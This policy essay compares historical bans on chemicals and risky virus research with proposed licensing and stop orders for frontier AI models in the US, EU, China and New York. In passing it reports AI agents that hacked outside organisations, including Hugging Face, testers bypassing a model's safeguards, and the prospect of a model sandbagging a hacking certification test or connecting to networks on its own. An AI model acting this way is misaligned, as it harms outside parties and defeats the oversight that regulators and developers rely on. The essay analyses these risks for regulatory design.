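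The three countries tried to leave little room for substitutes by describing families of molecules by their structure. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, estimates that there are roughly 300 billion possible variants, not counting those with ring-shaped side chains. Critics objected that some of these might be fairly harmless and that other dangerous families were missing. The second objection proved correct within three months of the change, when someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that combined features of two new listings but belonged to neither.

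Kelle concludes that no list of chemicals can be complete, though lists remain useful for inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban covered the Navalny poisoning, but it is harder to apply than a list, because an official who finds an unfamiliar chemical has to work out what its owner meant to do with it. The treaty allows members to demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in a suspected country, but none did so after the attack on Navalny. Instead, members sent Russia formal questions, and Russia replied with many documents that did not answer them.

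### The pause on virus experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters say it shows which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air.

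The ban was narrow. It covered only federal money, and researchers who were mid-grant were only asked to stop. It excluded purely computational studies and allowed exceptions for urgent public health or national security work, according to the U.S. government (2014). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially identified 18 projects that might be affected, although its infectious disease institute alone had awarded 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*.

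Scientists and officials disagreed about which experiments the U.S. funding pause covered. GBH's *Scientists fight for superbug research as U.S. pauses funding* (2014) reported that the pause interrupted attempts to breed a small laboratory animal that could catch MERS, and that researchers needed such an animal to test treatments. The NIH eventually paused 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions.

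A more bitter dispute concerned coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China, that the NIH had helped to fund. An NIH committee decided that the pause did not cover them. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that some of the hybrid viruses later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes, and that critics argue the committee was wrong. The rule depended on what scientists could reasonably expect before an experiment, so a bad result did not by itself prove a breach. A ban on training dangerous AI models would have the same difficulty.

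Pauses in gain-of-function research have tended to overrun. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that flu researchers agreed in 2012 to stop certain experiments for 60 days and resumed after more than eight months. The US government planned a 12-month pause in 2014, but it lasted 38 months, though exemptions let half of the affected projects continue.

In December 2017 the US government lifted its moratorium on funding high-risk virus research and had senior health officials review each risky proposal instead. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, called this a way of "regularizing the process", but the molecular biologist Richard Ebright objected that the new rules did not explicitly require benefits to exceed risks (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). Officials widened the reviews in 2024. In May 2025 a presidential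 order suspended the most dangerous work and called for a new policy, but the deadlines passed without one (Reason, 2025).

The new policy arrived in July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for work on any biological agent that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or the revival of an extinct pathogen, and that could seriously harm society. It describes this as a shift from lists to risk. It also imposes many more duties than the 2014 pause did:

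- Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the ban.
- An independent body reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered.
- A researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.
- Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

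The broad wording of the new US policy on risky pathogen research has again caused trouble. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The main American society for microbiologists fears that it will stop research needed against future outbreaks. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026 (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*), so it is too early to tell which of them is right.

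### Lists, purposes and inspectors

| Ban | How the law defines its target | Duties that support it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British drugs list | Named drugs and families | Licences for legitimate users | New variants kept appearing |
| British blanket ban | Effect on the mind | Almost none | Shop sales ended, street sales continued |
| BPA in receipts | One named chemical | Ordinary product rules | Industry switched to a close relative |
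| Montreal Protocol | List with adjustable limits | Yearly reports, trade controls | About 99% phased out |
| Biological weapons | Purpose | Yearly declarations, no inspectors | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Purpose, with lists for inspection | Declarations and inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some hidden use |
| US virus pause | Expected result, three virus types | Few | Half of the paused projects exempted |

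Bans that listed specific substances went out of date wherever a substitute was easy to make. Bans based on purpose or effect lasted longer, but someone then had to prove what a substance did or what its owner intended. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both methods. Its purpose-based ban covers weapons that haven't been invented yet, while its lists specify what companies must declare and where inspectors should look. If a list goes out of date, inspections become less effective, but the ban still applies.

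The two weapons treaties offer the closest comparison between a ban with inspectors and one without, since both define their target by purpose. The comparison is loose because the Soviet biological programme grew during the Cold War, whereas the chemical treaty took effect after it, when Russia and the United States already wanted to get rid of ageing stockpiles. A biological programme is also easier to hide, because a laboratory can destroy its cultures and grow new ones from a tiny sample. Inspectors might well have missed much of what Biopreparat did, but without a duty to admit them, the Soviet Union did not even have to prepare a plausible site for them to visit.

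The bans on CFCs and chemical weapons stockpiles, the two that eliminated most of what they targeted, both depended on duties to declare. Declarations worked best when someone could check them independently, by visiting a factory or sampling the air. The British blanket ban shows that a government can rely less on declarations and checks when the sellers are visible shops with a business to lose, and frontier developers are at least as visible as shops.

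### Copies, purposes and speed

Campaigners for AI red lines often cite these treaties as precedents, but a banned model would be harder to eliminate than shells filled with nerve agent, which inspectors could count and destroy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive, so a developer could delete it in front of an inspector and keep a hidden copy. Because inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy, they would have to concentrate on the training of models.

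Purpose is also harder to infer from a model than from a chemical. Nobody needs a tonne of sarin for medical research, so possessing that much shows that the owner has another purpose. A model has no comparable quantity. The same model can find a flaw in a hospital's software for an engineer who will repair it or a criminal who will exploit it, and the developer may serve both. A ban on models *intended* for attacks would, like the Texas law, work better against specialised tools than against general models. Evidence of purpose would have to come from the developer's conduct, such as whom it sells to and which safeguards it removes.

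Nuclear controls are based on quantities of material, so regulators do not have to judge its purpose. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* presents nuclear thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, as a model for AI. The plutonium threshold has lasted because the amount needed for a bomb has changed little over the decades, but a compute threshold in an AI treaty would need regular revision.

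The revision would also have to be fast. The Novichok listings took almost 20 months from the first proposal to legal effect. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would grow more than fortyfold in that period. The Montreal Protocol's six-month adjustments are closer to the speed AI would need, but they too begin with a scientific assessment and a meeting of governments. A ban on a fast-changing AI capability would probably need a standing technical body that can change the list itself, within limits that legislators set beforehand.

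The American virus policy leaves a gap for AI used in biology. It exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concerns. The ban applies once a federally funded researcher proposes to make the organism. That boundary made sense when turning a design into a living virus was the difficult part, but it does not stop the design from reaching people who do not apply for federal grants.

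## Bans that depend on evidence of safety

A conditional ban applies only until there is evidence of safety. A drug company, for instance, may sell a medicine once it has shown that the medicine is safe and works. The bans on CFCs and nerve agents, by contrast, apply however carefully a company handles the chemical. For frontier AI, a conditional ban could stop a dangerous model without stopping harmless ones, but only if the law specifies who has to prove what.

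### The five parts of a conditional ban

A complete conditional ban has five parts:

- a default, meaning whether the activity is lawful or unlawful before anyone produces evidence
- a trigger, such as a release, a test score or an amount of training compute
- the evidence that someone must produce to change the default, and how convincing it has to be
- a decision-maker who judges the evidence, which may be an agency, a court or the company itself
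- a route of appeal, including whether the decision stays in force during the appeal

A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until the decision-maker approves it, while a stop order halts an activity that was lawful until then. A company applying for a licence bears the burden of proof, so its product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. The same evidence would leave the product on sale under a stop-order regime, because the state bears the burden before it can issue the order.

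The burden matters a great deal for frontier models because tests of them are often inconclusive. Suppose a law sets the limit at a 10% success rate on a certain type of hacking task, and evaluators try a model on 100 such tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, the developer can afford at most 4 successes. To show with the same confidence that it is above 10%, the state needs at least 16. A model with between 5 and 15 successes is therefore unlawful under the licence and lawful under the stop order, even though the limit and the test are the same. (The figures assume that the tasks are independent and typical of real ones.)

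Many governments have people who can gather evidence but no one who can make decisions based on it. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost every body that evaluates AI models lacks the power to act on what it finds.

### Drug approval and reactor licensing

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since 1962 the company has had to wait for the agency's approval, so a slow review now keeps a drug off the market instead of letting it through. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting the application, and the trials before that usually take years. Patients who would have benefited go without the drug in the meantime, but the approval requirement also leads companies to run careful trials that many would otherwise skip.

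A product can change during a safety review and then need a second approval, as happened in reactor licensing. NuScale, an American company, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small 50-megawatt reactor, and said it had spent more than $500 million preparing the application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed the certification in January 2023. By then NuScale had redesigned the reactor to produce 77 megawatts. The new design needed its own approval, which NuScale received in May 2025.

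At the rate METR reports, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would grow almost sevenfold during a ten-month review like those used for drugs. A licensing review for frontier AI would therefore need to take only weeks, so evaluators would have to be ready before a developer submitted the model.

### The release bars in California and New York

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and some modified versions of them. Before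 training a covered model, a developer would also have had to be able to shut it down completely.

California's SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence. They would have judged the risk themselves, and to get an injunction, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. An early draft was closer to licensing, since it created a state Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify their safety determinations under penalty of perjury. Senator Scott Wiener, its sponsor, dropped both in August 2024 after objections from companies including Anthropic.

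Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections concern the criteria for applying the law, which the legislature could have changed while keeping the ban. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but left out the ban.

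New York went further in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a release ban into law. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that a duty to have safeguards in place before deployment is "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. The statute did not define "unreasonable risk", and JD Supra expected regulators or courts to settle the term's meaning.

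Amendments to New York's frontier AI law removed the ban in March 2026. Governor Hochul had made her signature conditional on them. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments also dropped a yearly independent audit.

New York still requires a large developer to publish how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law does not require any particular decision, so releasing a dangerous model breaks this part of the law only if the developer's own framework ruled the release out. The new regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, has broad power to make rules to carry out the act, but it would struggle to justify a rule restoring a ban the legislature had just deleted.

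### Europe's stop order and the companies' own promise

The EU has the clearest legal power to stop a frontier model. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request.

The article oddly requires more evidence for demanding safeguards than for withdrawing a model. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can have a model withdrawn if it finds the measure "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would still expect a withdrawal to be proportionate, so the Commission would be unwise to order one without an evaluation. A provider normally has the right to be heard before the decision and can challenge it in court, but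 a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

If a provider offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to settlements in EU competition law. Settling could produce safeguards in weeks rather than after years of litigation. It could also let a provider negotiate to avoid a withdrawal, and Christoph warns that the unit overseeing the most capable models is small. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice".

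No use of Article 93 is publicly known as of early December 2026, but the Commission has started the steps that lead to it:

- On 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported.
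- In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Commission could withdraw a model from customers but could not stop the developer from testing it.

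Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The Commission could rehearse a withdrawal with a provider and its cloud partners to find out how long it would take to cut off every customer.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the model's systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. The default is therefore strict and covers use inside the company, but the company is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable.

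### China's assessment and filing

China has come closest to licensing AI models before release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although this is formally a filing, in practice officials test the model, and the provider waits for them to accept the filing before launching the service.

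A 2024 technical standard set unusually specific requirements for evidence of safety. Providers were to compile at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permissible ones, so a provider could not pass by making the model refuse everything.

Chinese regulators had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, which shows that an agency can review models in large numbers and is good evidence that prior approval is workable. The scheme is poor evidence that prior approval prevents catastrophes, because the tests mostly concern the content of a model's output, including on politics, and a model could pass them while being highly capable of hacking. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

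### The American order against Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and the licensing requirement had the effect of a worldwide ban.

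*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could enable a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department had published no test or limit that could have settled the disagreement.

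The order was also hard to appeal. The export control statute exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed on 23 June argued that using a model through the internet is not an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's legal basis novel and uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the department lifted the order on 30 June. The order had been in force for 18 days, and no court had ruled on it.

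Anthropic then promised to submit its frontier models for federal testing before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government thus pressured a single company into something close to the prior review that the government's own executive order had left voluntary.

The order shows that a government can cut customers off from a frontier model within hours. It also shows why a stop order needs a written standard. Italy's privacy regulator handled this better in 2023. It blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks, but gave OpenAI a list of conditions for restoring the service.

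### A draft clause on autonomous hacking

The following invented clause uses the test of 100 hacking tasks and the 10% limit, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

A large frontier developer may not give anyone outside the company access to a model until the Office has certified it. The developer must show, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds at fewer than 10% of the Office's current intrusion tasks. Testers must run the model with the safeguards it will have when deployed, and may try to defeat them. The developer may appeal to a court, which must decide within 14 days. The ban remains in force during the appeal.

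A model that completes 4 of the 100 tasks gets a certificate and one that completes 5 does not, though the difference could easily be luck. A developer could also keep retesting a model until it passes. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 2.4% chance of passing once, but a 21% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on new tasks. The clause should therefore require the Office to count every attempt.

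It could also replace the single cutoff with tiers. A model with up to 4 successes could go on general release, one with 5 to 15 could go only to vetted customers, and one with 16 or more would stay inside the company. Anthropic voluntarily took a similar approach when it first gave Mythos only to selected users. Even then, somebody may find a way around a model's safeguards a month after it is certified, so the Office would need the power to issue stop orders as well as licences.

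The test will become obsolete as software companies fix the flaws on which its tasks depend and attackers move to new ones. A model could then fail nearly all the old tasks, receive its certificate and still break into current systems easily. Another weakness is that the developer wants a low score, and a model that deliberately performs badly would pass. The Office would therefore also need to inspect how the model approached the tasks.

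If each set of tasks expired after six months, the Office would have to replace it, but the law must also cover late replacements. A delay by the Office would block every new model if certificates required a current test, and would allow every new model if developers could release without a certificate. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's policy blueprint because it would let a developer release its model if the government's testing centre missed a deadline. Under a sensible middle course, the Office would review each new model individually while the test was out of date, and models already on the market could stay there for another 60 days.

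The draft would not have covered models used only inside a company, so it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had not given outsiders access to the main model involved. SB 53, which is already law, has the same gap because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, according to Counsel Stack. A federal bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines the term the same way. SB 1047's ban covered in-house use, but it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, which OpenAI could have said it was doing.

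A developer has to run a model to test it, so the clause cannot ban all in-house use. It could instead forbid the developer to run an uncertified model anywhere the model can reach an outside network. If the clause said "may not connect" rather than "can reach", a developer could reply that it had never meant to connect the model and that the model had made the connection without its involvement.

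These repairs make the clause about three times as long, and it now needs an office with skilled testers, a private set of tasks, and staff to replace those tasks twice a year. It also covers only one dangerous ability. A law that treated biological weapons or evasion of human control in the same way would need different tests, and no satisfactory test for evasion exists yet.

### Delay, incumbents, capture and weak tests

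Even a short review puts a frontier developer at a disadvantage, because its rivals keep improving their models in the meantime. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House cut its voluntary review from 90 days to 30 before the president signed the order. An agency could reduce the delay further by testing alongside the developer's own evaluators in the last weeks of development. Some delay is unavoidable if models are checked before release, but a month seems reasonable for a model that could help kill thousands of people.

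Critics also suspect large companies of asking for licences to keep out smaller ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation in June, when Dario Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Those limits would spare nearly all start-ups, but a growing rival would face the full cost as soon as it crossed them. If the state paid for the tests and required Anthropic's existing models to pass them too, incumbents would gain little.

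A regulator can come under the influence of the companies it licenses, but the American order points to another danger, that politicians may use the power against a company they dislike. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Written reasons, a quick appeal and a published limit that applies to every developer would make such favouritism harder to hide. They would also help against a regulator that is too friendly to industry, because outsiders could see when it had waived its own standard.

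Weak tests are a harder problem, since a conditional ban does little good if its test misses too many dangerous models. A very strict standard does not solve this, because a condition that no model can meet amounts to a full ban. Anthropic said that applying the standard behind the June order to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but testers can usually find some way around a model's safeguards.

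A regulator could ask instead how much a model adds to the harm people can already do with other tools. This is fairer, but each developer could then use the last dangerous model to excuse the next. To prevent this, the comparison should use a fixed starting point, such as the tools available on a stated date. For dangers that nobody can test well, the law could require other evidence, including proof that the model's weights are secure and that the developer can shut the model down. These safeguards limit the damage if the test was wrong, though they do not show that the model is harmless.

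### Keeping the trigger current

A legislature can delegate updates to a trigger, as the AI Act does by letting the European Commission change its compute threshold. But after the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. In the United States, Congress would have to grant such a power clearly, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

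SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after, a power that SB 53 does not give. In its full framework, Anthropic also proposes a yearly review of which developers the rules cover, and adds that courts and procedures should restrain the agency's discretion. A year between reviews is too long for a limit based on capability, given how fast models improve. The law could add reviews that start automatically, for example when any model completes half of the current tasks or when a certified model causes a serious incident.

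Expiry dates put pressure on whoever would be worse off after they pass. Developers gain by delaying renewal if the ban expires, but they have a reason to cooperate with the next test if each certificate expires. Certificates should therefore be valid only for short periods, while the ban should last until the legislature repeals it.

The American executive order of June uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the government may review. Officials can change a secret test quickly, and developers cannot train a model to beat it. But companies cannot plan for a limit they have never seen, which is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but unfair in one that carries penalties. The agency could publish the limit, some sample tasks and a description of the dangerous ability being tested, and keep the other tasks secret.

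Britain's drug laws offer a useful model for acting quickly while requiring the legislature's consent for lasting rules. Since 2011, ministers have been able to ban the supply of a new drug for up to a year while their advisers study it, but a permanent ban needs Parliament's approval. An AI regulator could likewise tighten a limit immediately for a period of six months. The old limit would then return unless the legislature had voted to keep the new one.
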